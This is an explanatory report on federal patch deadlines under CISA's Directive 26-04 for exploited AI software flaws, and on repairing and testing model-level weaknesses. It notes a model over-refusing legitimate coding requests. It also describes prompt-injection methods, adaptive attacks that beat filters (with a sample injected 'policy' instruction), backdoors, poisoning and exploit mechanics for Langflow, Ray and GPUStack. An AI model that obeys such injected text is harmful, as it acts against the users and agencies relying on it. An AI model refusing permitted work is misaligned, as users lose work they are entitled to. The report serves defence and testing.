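A CVE entry is of little use to an agency that doesn't know it runs the affected product, which can easily happen with AI software. Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many computers, has a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Developers often install Ray as a Python package inside their own projects, so it may never appear among the applications that an IT department tracks. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* therefore advises organisations to look for Ray on developers' machines, in containers (self-contained bundles of software) and in cloud systems.

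### Finding the AI software

A 2022 law requires yearly inventories of AI use cases, and most civilian agencies already publish theirs. Each entry typically describes what the AI is for, which office uses it and what stage the project has reached. The benefits office's assistant might appear as "drafting replies to claimants". That shows the public how the government uses AI, but a security team also needs to know that the office built the assistant with, say, version 1.10.0 of Langflow, a popular tool for building agents.

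Even as lists of uses, the inventories have been incomplete and sometimes wrong. The GAO reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given complete information on each one. Two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. In February 2024 the GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses listed by Homeland Security was not AI. These audits are old and the inventories have grown a lot since, so the figures are only a rough guide to their quality today. Even if an agency corrected every error the GAO found, it might still not know which version of Langflow it runs.

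A bill of materials comes closer to what a security team needs. For ordinary software, it lists a program's components. An AI bill of materials also lists the model and its version, the model that developers adapted it from, and the datasets they trained it on.

The software part of such a list is already useful. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes an organisation's requests on to many companies' models. It contains Starlette, a small open-source library for building web services. CISA listed a flaw in Starlette on September 2, 2026 and set a deadline of September 16, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). An agency that had never chosen to install Starlette might still have had it inside LiteLLM. With a bill of materials, staff could have found it in one search instead of having to know how LiteLLM's developers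 had built it.

The part that covers models and datasets matters less for deadlines now, because CISA's deadlines do not depend on it. But if someone found a backdoor in a widely used public model, the agency could use this part to look for every system built on that model, including retrained copies with new names. This works only if suppliers disclose what they built on, and commercial developers often disclose little about their training data.

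Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets the current deadlines, also requires agencies to identify and tag every asset of theirs that outsiders can reach, and to confirm their exposed network addresses and domain names to CISA every quarter. A tag on a server does not show that it runs Langflow, so someone still has to match the list of machines to the list of components before the agency can apply a deadline.

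### From severity scores to four questions

CISA issued Directive 26-04 on June 10, 2026 and revoked two earlier directives, ExecutiveGov reported. Directive 19-02, from 2019, set deadlines for internet-facing systems by severity score, giving agencies 15 days to fix a flaw rated critical and 30 days to fix one rated high. Directive 22-01, from 2021, set up the KEV catalog and required agencies to fix each listed flaw by the date in its entry. For recent flaws, that date was normally two weeks after listing. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a date, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

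The severity score is not one of the factors in the new directive. This is a sensible change for AI software, because the scores hardly distinguish one exploited flaw from another and so are little help in deciding which to fix first. The Langflow flaw discussed below scores 9.8 out of 10, as do flaws in GPUStack, which runs models across a group of machines, and MONAI Label, which helps specialists label medical images. The Ray flaw scores 9.4, and one in MLflow, which keeps track of machine-learning projects, scores 9.3. Several of these flaws let a stranger run code without logging in, and a flaw of that kind scores near the top of the scale in almost any product.

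Scoring model-level flaws poses a different problem, because the standard formula has no place for an attack's success rate. For example, an analyst scoring the attack in which the benefits assistant obeys a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter can rate the attack's complexity only as low or high. Offices can adjust the score for local conditions, such as whether the assistant can send email, but then each office has to do its own analysis, and the score is no longer a common measure.

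In place of a score, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) has agencies work from four questions:

- **KEV listing.** Is the flaw, as identified by its CVE number, in CISA's catalog?
- **Exposure.** Can outsiders reach the vulnerable machine over a public network such as the internet?
- **Automation.** Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit the flaw?
- **Technical impact.** Does a successful attack give the attacker partial or total control?

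The agency determines whether a machine is exposed, since only it knows how its network is set up. According to the patching company Automox, an agency that cannot show that a machine is unexposed must treat it as exposed. This is another reason to keep a good inventory.

CISA answers the other three and publishes the results through a service called Vulnrichment, which it says covers every CVE. On the day the directive came out, however, Garrity reported in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVEs had CISA's answers on automation and impact. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells such answers and so gains if agencies think CISA's coverage is poor. The gap should matter least for flaws in the KEV catalog, which CISA has already examined, and most for unlisted flaws in little-known AI libraries, where an agency may have to judge for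 itself whether an attack can be automated.

The CERT Coordination Center's guide for people who have to apply the directive, *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, gives the exact definitions. A flaw counts as automatable if attackers can reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. Control is total if the attacker can make the vulnerable software do anything, or can read all the information on the system that contains it. Anything less is partial, including a small random chance of total control.

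The four answers give sixteen combinations, which CERT/CC sets out with their deadlines:

| Can outsiders reach it? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, with triage |
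| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, with triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, with triage |

"Next upgrade" means the agency may wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. "Triage" means forensic triage, a quick examination to find out whether an attacker has already got in.

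An agency must carry out triage when a flaw is in the catalog, gives total control, and is either automatable or on an exposed machine. Summaries tend to get this requirement wrong. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, mentions triage only for a flaw that meets all four conditions. Automox complains that most early coverage described the directive as a count of how many conditions a flaw meets. A count is not enough, because a listed, automatable flaw requires triage if it gives total control of an internal server but not if it gives partial control of an exposed one, though both meet three conditions.

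The directive expressly allows deadlines to change as the facts change, according to Inside Privacy. A deadline may become longer if an administrator disconnects an exposed server from the internet, and it will usually become shorter if CISA adds the flaw to the catalog. Agencies can therefore gain time by disconnecting a machine they cannot patch at once, a common problem with AI software that developers have customised. Disconnecting the machine does not always help, though, as the Langflow case shows.

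### The December deadline and the FedRAMP rule

Agencies had until August 7, 2026 to revise their policies, and have until December 7, 2026 to start evaluating and fixing flaws on the new schedule. The directive also applies to systems that a company operates for an agency, but it binds the company only through its contract, so agencies must review their contracts and change them where necessary.

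Wiley Rein called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It pointed out in its alert that three days is enough only if a patch already exists, and that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws without a patch or attacks that begin before a flaw enters the catalog. Having no guidance for flaws without a patch is a serious problem at the model level, where patches are rare.

Many agencies use models through a cloud service and never run the software themselves. The important rules for these services come from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which certifies cloud products for government use. On June 16, FedRAMP (2026) announced that its new rules on vulnerabilities would become mandatory on December 7, 2026, to match the directive. It had planned to make them mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Under the new schedule, a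 provider that is not ready by December 7 can keep its certification until March 7, 2027, if it follows a corrective plan and all agencies are told. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

FedRAMP told providers that the monthly scans most of them relied on were no longer enough. Providers must fix flaws in the KEV catalog by CISA's deadlines unless they have a valid technical reason not to. They may postpone the full repair of other flaws if they first reduce the danger until attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet.

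The FedRAMP rules are stricter than the directive in two respects. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise, so the deadline is shorter if CISA has not answered that question. They must also judge whether the vulnerability is likely to be reachable from the internet, which FedRAMP considers a more demanding test than whether the machine is exposed. It is a better test for the benefits assistant, which may run on an internal network but reads whatever strangers send in.

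### One Langflow flaw and four answers

On July 17, 2026, IBM published CVE-2026-9198, a flaw in Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. Langflow's login function gave an administrator's access token to anyone on the network who asked for one, and its function for checking code also ran that code. On a default installation, an attacker could use the first to get a token and the second to run any program on the server. IBM advised users to upgrade to version 1.10.1.

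CIRCL's *CVE-2026-9198 (GCVE-0-2026-9198)* (2026) reproduces CISA's findings that attackers could automate the attack and that it gave total control. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on August 4, set a deadline of August 7 and marked the entry as requiring triage. According to the table, a listed flaw with those two findings gets a three-day deadline and requires triage whether or not the server is exposed. Disconnecting a Langflow server on August 4 would therefore have made it safer without extending the agency's deadline.

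CISA's answers are dated July 17. The table gives an exposed server three days even without a listing, so the new schedule would have required a fix by July 20, more than two weeks before CISA listed the flaw. The listing would only have added triage. An internal server would have had 60 days, until mid-September, and the listing would have cut that to three days. The directive thus makes more difference to exposed AI servers before a listing, when the old catalog rules set no deadline, than after it.

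The record also includes a widely used model's estimate of how likely the flaw is to be exploited in the next 30 days. The estimate was under 2% on August 4, the day CISA listed the flaw as exploited, and had risen to about 29% by October 10. Agencies that waited for the estimate to rise would have acted far too late in this case, which supports CISA's decision to rely on evidence of attacks.

Earlier Langflow flaws had longer deadlines. CISA listed CVE-2026-33017 on March 25 with a deadline of April 8 (GCVE, 2026). It listed CVE-2025-34291 on May 21 with a deadline of June 4. Agencies had two weeks to fix each flaw, the usual period under Directive 22-01. CVE-2026-33017 was also a code-injection flaw involving a missing login check, so the shorter deadline in August is probably due more to the new schedule than to greater danger.

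But CISA had already set a three-day deadline for AI software a month before Directive 26-04 made such deadlines routine. According to the National Vulnerability Database, CISA listed a LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42208, on May 8 and wanted it fixed by May 11. It could do this under Directive 22-01, which let it shorten the usual period in cases of grave risk.

It is less clear how binding the August 7 date was, because agencies had until December to adopt the new schedule. NVD's *CVE-2026-9198 Detail* shows the overlap, with a standard notice referring readers to Directive 22-01 just above a required action to follow Directive 26-04. A cautious agency would have treated August 7 as binding.

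### The AI entries in the KEV catalog

The first Langflow entry dates from May 2025, before Trump signed the order that brought AI into these procedures. Since then CISA has added at least ten more flaws in software made mainly for building or running AI:

| Product | Identifier | Type of flaw | Dates in the catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 | Code injection | Added May 5, 2025 |
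| Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection, missing login check | March 25 to April 8, 2026 |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42208 | SQL injection | May 8 to May 11, 2026 |
| Langflow | CVE-2025-34291 | Failure to check where requests come from | May 21 to June 4, 2026 |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 | Missing check on users' permissions | Due June 22, 2026 |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection, login bypass | August 4 to August 7, 2026 |
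| Ray | CVE-2025-62593 | Weak protection against browser-based attacks | Added August 17, 2026 |
| MLflow | CVE-2026-64849 | Server-side request forgery | Added August 2026 |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-59822 | Faulty login check | September 2 to September 16, 2026 |
| GPUStack | CVE-2026-102895 | Faulty login check | November 9 to November 12, 2026 |
| MONAI Label | CVE-2026-133968 | Path traversal | Added November 23, 2026 |

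The ten AI entries from 2026 make up about 3% of that year's additions to the catalog, which KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) put at 324 up to November 27. The share would be larger if it included general-purpose programs that AI systems often depend on, such as Starlette. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* has entries for Marimo, a notebook program that data scientists use, but the tracker also covers exploited flaws from outside the catalog, so its entries do not prove that CISA has listed Marimo.

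All eleven are ordinary software flaws, and several are types that web developers have known about for decades. The 2025 Langflow flaw was in the same code-checking function that attackers used again in 2026 (Paganini, 2025, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). Ray's developers tried to block requests from web browsers by checking whether the sender's identification began with "Mozilla", but browsers can change that identification (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*). GPUStack treated any request that seemed to come from its own machine as coming from the administrator, and an attacker could fake this with one line in the request (KIberblick, 2026, *GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin*). In MONAI Label, an attacker could write files outside the folder meant for them.

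Upgrading fixes these flaws, as it does those in other software. Ray 2.52.0, MLflow 3.15.0, LiteLLM 1.84.0 and GPUStack 2.2.0 each remove the flaw in question. Prompt upgrades sometimes also fix flaws that CISA has not yet listed. LiteLLM 1.83.7 fixed the flaw with a May 11 deadline, and Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that the same version fixed the one with a June 22 deadline. An agency that installed it in May had therefore already fixed the second flaw.

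There is no sign of a model-level flaw in the catalog. At the end of November, 0dayNews listed neither OpenAI nor Anthropic as a vendor. It did list Google, Meta and Microsoft, which also make models, but no known entry concerns prompt injection, poisoned data or backdoored weights.

The catalog would probably contain no model-level flaws even if attackers exploited them often, because such flaws are hard to list under the criteria that CISA set in 2021. A flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update from the supplier. Many model-level flaws never receive a CVE number, an injected instruction may leave little evidence, and retraining rarely removes the weakness completely.

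If the benefits assistant's weakness did receive a CVE number, the deadline for fixing it would depend partly on how the office reads the word "exposed". The assistant is on an internal network, so on a literal reading it is not exposed, although any claimant can send it text. If the model obeys the hidden instruction only occasionally, the chance of total control may be small enough for the office to treat control as partial. On those readings, and if the weakness is not in the KEV catalog, the office would have 60 days if attackers could automate the attack, for example by sending letters through a web form. Otherwise, it could wait until the next upgrade. If the office counted the assistant as exposed, it would have 14 days if the attack could be automated and 60 if it could not. None of these deadlines seems absurd, but an agent that handles mail from strangers should count as exposed.

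Even for ordinary flaws, a deadline that starts with a catalog entry can come late. CERT.UG's *LiteLLM Pre-Authentication SQL Injection*, from Uganda's national response team, states that attackers were using the May flaw 36 hours after its publication. The delay was much longer with MONAI Label. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) describes a campaign against universities in East Asia that began on September 8 and lasted about two days. AI agents working for an attacker with suspected links to China found the previously unreported flaw and exploited it in about 11 minutes. CISA listed it on November 23, eleven weeks after the campaign began. A three-day deadline could not have protected the first victims, though it may protect agencies from later attackers who copy the method.

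### Stolen credentials and connected tools

CISA's assessment of technical impact covers only the software or machine that contains the flaw, but much of the danger from a flaw in AI software may be to other systems. A program that connects models to data and tools has to hold the passwords and keys for them, so an attacker who takes over the program can steal those too.

The LiteLLM flaw listed in May, for example, let a stranger copy the gateway's database with one crafted request, including the keys to every AI provider account it managed. An agency might have one gateway serving dozens of offices. The attacker could then use the models at the agency's expense and, depending on the provider, perhaps read files stored in the accounts. The flaw's technical impact may well be "total", the highest rating available, but that rating is the same for an empty test server as for a gateway that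 holds the keys to forty other systems.

Severity scores have the same limit. IBM scored CVE-2026-9198 with "scope" unchanged, which is normal for such a flaw and means that the score covers only harm within the vulnerable system. But Langflow typically holds keys for models, passwords for databases and tokens for other services, as the security company Indusface points out, and an attacker who controls the server gets access to all of them. The score would have been 10 if IBM had set the scope to changed.

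The problem is worse when CISA judges that a flaw gives an attacker only "partial" control, because the agency then gets more time to fix it. On September 2, CISA listed a LiteLLM flaw with a deadline of two weeks and a flaw in Kestra, a general workflow program, with a deadline of three days. A flaw in the catalog gets 14 days on both exposed and internal machines only if CISA judges that it gives partial control and that attacks can't be automated, so CISA probably judged the LiteLLM flaw that way. Yet eSecurity Planet reports that an attacker with a made-up token could open a session with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and potentially use whatever tools the agency had set up. "Partial" is a fair description if the only tool looks up public holidays, but if the tools can read case files and send email, the attacker may not need control of LiteLLM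 at all.

CISA could hardly have given a different answer, because only the agencies themselves can know which tools they have connected. The directive's deadlines are maximums, so agencies can fix flaws sooner. They could reasonably treat a flaw in any AI gateway or agent platform with access to sensitive systems as if its impact were total. For the September LiteLLM flaw, that would have meant fixing an exposed gateway within three days.

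Installing the patch by the deadline does not revoke stolen credentials. An attacker who copied a database password from Langflow on August 3 could still have used it on August 8, after the agency had upgraded and a scanner had confirmed the new version. Intruders in GPUStack could also create their own access keys, which worked from anywhere. The agency has to replace every credential that the vulnerable program held and delete any that it does not recognise. To do that within three days, it needs a list of those credentials before the attack. Neither a use-case inventory nor an ordinary bill of materials provides one.

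## Fixing a flaw in the model and checking the fix

A scanner can confirm that an agency has fixed the August Langflow flaw, but the benefits office has no equivalent check for whether its assistant still follows hidden instructions in claimants' letters. Most repairs only make that attack succeed less often. Calling the assistant "patched" can only mean that specific attacks, tried a given number of times against a particular setup, now succeed rarely enough for the office to accept.

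A mathematical result from NIST suggests that this will not change. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth, to AI guardrails such as training-data checks, input filters and approval steps. According to NIST's announcement of June 9, 2026, no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

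The proof concerns statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer can print this forbidden prompt". Many such statements are true, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many short programs. Suppose a guardrail could prove one of these statements for every n. A small program could then search through prompts and proofs until it found such a proof, and print the prompt. The program needs only about log n bits to store n, so for large n it is shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement just proven. Some of these statements must therefore be true but impossible for the guardrail to prove. Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which limit the length of a prompt but still accept far more prompts than anyone could test.

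The proof supports the practical conclusion less firmly than the announcement implies. The true statement that the guardrail cannot prove is about the length of a program, and a filter can block a prompt without proving it. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, so the useful question is whether attackers can get past guardrails that still let ordinary work through. Only experiments can answer that. With or without the proof, NIST is right to recommend searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and planning to limit the damage and recover quickly.

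### Cutting permissions

The fastest repair is to take away the tool the attacker wants to use. The benefits office can disconnect its assistant from email in minutes, well within any of CISA's deadlines, without help from the company that holds the model's weights. After that, no wording in a letter can make the assistant send an email. The model will still follow the hidden instruction, though, so an attacker might get it to misstate a claimant's income in a draft. The clerks will also have to send every reply themselves.

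It can be hard to tell which tools are safe to leave connected. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine tasks, but together they amount to a ransomware attack (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*).

A milder option is to keep the tool and require a person to approve each use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users of its browser agent to check approval requests carefully, limit the accounts the agent is logged in to, and give it narrow instructions. Requiring approval keeps the assistant more useful, but a clerk who approves two hundred emails a day will probably stop reading them.

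### Filtering inputs and outputs

An agency can put its own filters around a vendor's model, but only the vendor can change the filters inside its service. When the UK's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, OpenAI responded to some by changing its products and to others by retraining the classifiers that monitor its models.

Many filters are themselves models, and attackers can fool them too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences using adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detection models, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% against a fourth. One successful message told an assistant that company policy required it to log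 each calendar change by deleting a tracking file. The message looks like a routine office instruction, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also block genuine messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

Fixed rules in ordinary code are harder to get around. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a model's standing instructions and used an automated attacker to try to extract them. They found no leaks in 15,000 attacks when a filter blocked every reply that contained text from those instructions. But the researchers, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, checked for leaks by searching the replies for much the same text, so both the filter and the check would have missed a password spelled backwards.

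The benefits office could use a stronger rule, such as blocking any email to an address that isn't already in the claimant's file. This would stop the attack in the letter, but it would also block some legitimate emails, such as the first one to a claimant's new lawyer.

Rewriting the standing instructions is just as quick. Anthropic did this on its consumer service to address most of the safety shortcomings it had found in its June 2026 models, and left changes in training to later releases. Rewriting instructions is a weak defence against prompt injection, however. Nasr and colleagues tested two versions, marking off the trusted text and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

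### Returning to an earlier model

If a new version of a model introduced a flaw, the agency can go back to the old version, as long as the vendor still offers it or the agency has its own copy of the weights. This removes any flaws the new version introduced, including backdoors, but also brings back any that the new version had fixed.

Returning to an earlier model can make a system more or less secure. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where models act as agents, including when facing prompt injection. An agency worried about injected instructions might reasonably have stayed with 4.7. But in a coding test that Anthropic published in July, 7.03% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against its successor, Opus 5. Returning from Opus 5 to 4.8 would have brought back much of the weakness. The older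 model may also do the agency's work less well, or respond badly to instructions written for the newer one.

### Further training and retraining

In further training, the developer shows the model many attacks and rewards it for ignoring them and finishing its task. If the vendor holds the weights, only the vendor can do this. An agency that runs a downloaded model could do it itself, given enough computing power and expertise.

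Training a model on attacks prepared in advance has given poor protection against adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to get past the defence. Meta SecAlign was trained this way, and its developers reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on a standard test. Nasr and colleagues raised this to 96% with adaptive attacks. They argued that training works better when the attacks keep improving while the model learns.

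OpenAI has since tried this on a large scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) rewarded one model for breaking others and the others for resisting, so that both sides had to improve. They used about as much computing power as the equivalent training stage for a commercial GPT-5 model. They then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red. In an exercise held out from training, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6. On the hardest held-out attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the time.

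Anthropic, a competitor, measured much less progress on a different set of injections. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against the most capable version of GPT-5.6, compared with 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Anthropic's own model came first in that comparison, which is a reason for some caution, but both results could well be right. *PIArena* (2026) found that prompt injection defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

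Training can also make a model refuse too often. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also turned down more legitimate ones. A benefits assistant with the same fault might refuse to process a letter because it mentions a stolen password.

Poisoned data takes the longest to repair, because further training may leave a backdoor in place. Engineers have to find the bad examples, delete them and train the model again, and any examples they miss will still influence it. Nasr and colleagues note that researchers have regularly broken defences against poisoning and backdoors, so the agency should test a supposedly clean model as well. Cleaning the data also does little about prompt injection, since the model will still learn to follow instructions. For a large commercial model, only the vendor has the data and the weights,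 and it may have to repeat most of a very expensive training run. An agency could retrain its own small model much sooner, but it would then need to test all of the new model's behaviour.

### A worked acceptance test

Suppose the vendor retrains the benefits assistant's model. Before the fix, the hidden-instruction attack succeeded in 30 of 500 trials, or 6%. After the fix, it succeeds in none of 300. If the rate were still 6%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.94^300, or about one in 100 million, so the fix has clearly lowered the attack's success rate.

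It has not shown that the rate is zero. If each trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in 300 trials is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

(Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.) At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability

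1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show it. The office would need about 5,800 trials without a success to show, with the same confidence, that the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is no more than 5%.

The calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that the result of one does not affect another. It also assumes that the testers recognise every success, that the live assistant has the same setup as the one they tested, and that real attacks resemble the test attacks. If the vendor trained the model on those 300 attacks, the result is weak evidence of how it would handle others.

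In practice, successful attacks cluster in some scenarios. Anthropic ran its coding test on 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. If every attempt against Opus 5 had had the same 0.56% chance of success, about 27 scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Opus 4.5, an older model, showed the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100, where independent attempts would have given 99%.

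With clustering, the formula overstates the chances of an attacker who keeps sending a letter that never works. Clustering also makes a clean test less reassuring. Suppose the office's 300 trials were 30 letters tried ten times each, and each letter either always works or never does. The office has then tested only 30 letters, and as many as 10% of all such letters could still work.

### Attackers who adapt

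The weakest assumption is that real attacks resemble the test attacks. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built 100 scenarios in which an agent had tools for two unrelated jobs, such as booking a tutor and recording blood pressure. They hid text in a result from one job to try to make the agent use a tool from the other. Sixteen attacking agents wrote these texts, working in eight teams, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts.

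When two weaker Gemini models ran the attack on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, they broke none of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries at each. For 15,000 tries without a success, the acceptance-test formula would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.02%. When Argon itself ran the attack, it broke 13 scenarios within 150 tries at each and 34 within 320. Both tests targeted the same model, so the first result mostly reflected the weakness of the attackers.

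These figures probably overstate the danger to a well-defended system, because the researchers turned off the protections outside the model and asked for harmless actions, which a model may be less likely to refuse. But a short test can make a defence look stronger than it is, even when the attacker is capable. Deep and colleagues found that none of the defences that relied on a model had broken completely after 250 attacks, though all had begun to leak. When the attacks continued, every one broke, the first after about 390 attacks and the last after about 2,770. Each time, the attacker made little progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeded.

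Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try. A claimant who sent the benefits office 300 suspicious letters would probably be noticed. But if he knew which commercial model the office used, he could practise on a copy. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

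The office should therefore treat 1% as a bound only for the attack it tested, and have a strong adaptive attacker try to break the repaired assistant before reconnecting it to email.

### When the vendor changes the model

A vendor can change a model, and therefore the result of a test, without telling the agency. When OpenAI announced a retrained model for its browser agent in December 2025, it had already given the model to all users. An agency that had tested the agent a month earlier might have found that a flaw was gone without having done anything to fix it. A change can also introduce a flaw, as the move from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 could have done for an agency whose service always used the newest version.

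Requesting a fixed model version helps, but other parts of the service can still change. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese blog post, concludes from Anthropic's documentation that the company does not swap the weights behind a fixed model identifier. The serving software, default settings and instructions in its apps can change under the same product name. Anthropic also describes classifiers that pass some requests from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, which was easier to manipulate in Anthropic's tests.

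Settings and safeguards can matter as much as the version. "Thinking" in this table means that the model reasons at length before answering:

| Model and setting in Anthropic's tests | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding, thinking | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, no thinking | 17.44% | 4.11% |
| Opus 4.8, browser, thinking | 31.5% | 0.08% |
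| Opus 4.8, browser, no thinking | 17.8% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5, coding, thinking | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Opus 5, browser, thinking | 3.70% | 0% |

Thinking made Opus 4.8 safer in the coding test but less safe in the browser. Results can differ even more between tasks. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that attackers had a 78.6% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts when it operated a computer through its screen.

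To compare a later test with an earlier one, an agency needs to keep:

- the date, the exact model identifier and, if the service reveals it, the model that answered each request
- the full standing instructions, the thinking setting, and the assistant's tools and permissions
- the filters in use and their versions
- the text of every attack, the number of times testers tried it, and the model or tool that wrote it
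- the model's complete outputs and the rule for counting a success

Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the model called the right tool with almost exactly the details the attacker wanted. Under that rule, an assistant that emailed out a different person's file than the attacker wanted would normally count as having resisted, though the benefits office would want to count it as a breach.

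The office should also withhold some of its attacks from the vendor, so that it can check whether a fix works on attacks the vendor did not train on. It can then rerun the same set of attacks regularly and after every announced change. Fifty independent trials would detect a return to the old 6% rate about 95% of the time, but would miss a rise to 1% more often than not. Rerunning the same attacks also would not reveal a new kind of attack, so the office still needs occasional new adaptive tests.

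## Indicators that an AI system has been compromised

After repairing the benefits assistant, the office still does not know whether someone had already used the flaw. The assistant may have processed a letter with a hidden instruction months before anyone ran a test. Section 5(b) directs agencies to share indicators of compromise for AI systems but does not define them. Conventional indicators, such as file fingerprints and network addresses, work well when an attacker hides malicious code in a model file. They work much less well when the attacker has changed how the model behaves or has only sent it persuasive text.

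### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator is specific (it rarely appears where there has been no attack), easy to check, hard for the attacker to change, and means the same thing in another organisation's records. Few indicators do well on all four.

*Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) uses a ranking called the Pyramid of Pain, which sorts indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes are at the bottom. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents by a standard formula. It identifies that exact file and practically nothing else, so an attacker can defeat it with a trivial change to the file. Network addresses and domain names take more effort to replace, and the attacker's tools and methods, at the top, take the most. But methods are much harder for defenders to work out,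 and they match more innocent activity. In January 2023 AlienVault, an open collection of indicators, listed about 5.5 million hashes of one common type, but only about 27,000 families of malicious software and 631 attacking groups.

Indicators that are easy to change are still useful, because attackers don't always change them. Paine and colleagues describe a campaign by APT33, a group that the security industry believes is state-sponsored. Investigators shared nine hashes and email subject lines, five network addresses and seven domain names, which other organisations could then search for on their own networks. An organisation can also search its old records, so an indicator found in May can reveal a break-in from March. Each indicator should come with context, such as when it was last seen in use, and defenders should drop it when it goes out of date. Otherwise it will mostly produce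 false alarms.

### Malicious model files

Many developers save models in pickle, a Python file format. Pickle is one of the formats that can contain an attacker's commands, which run when someone loads the file.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a review from the telecoms company Orange, gives examples of indicators from Hugging Face, the most widely used website for sharing models. The security company ReversingLabs investigated two malicious models there and published four hashes and one network address. Each model has one hash for a pickle file and another for a PyTorch file. PyTorch, a popular AI toolkit, normally packs a pickle inside a larger archive, so the same malicious code can need a separate hash for each layer of packaging.

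An agency can automatically compute the hash of every model file and compare it with a list of hashes of known malicious files. A match proves that the agency has the malicious file, though not that anyone loaded it. A connection to the attacker's address in the network logs is better evidence that the file's malicious code ran. The hash remains a useful indicator as long as copies of that exact file circulate.

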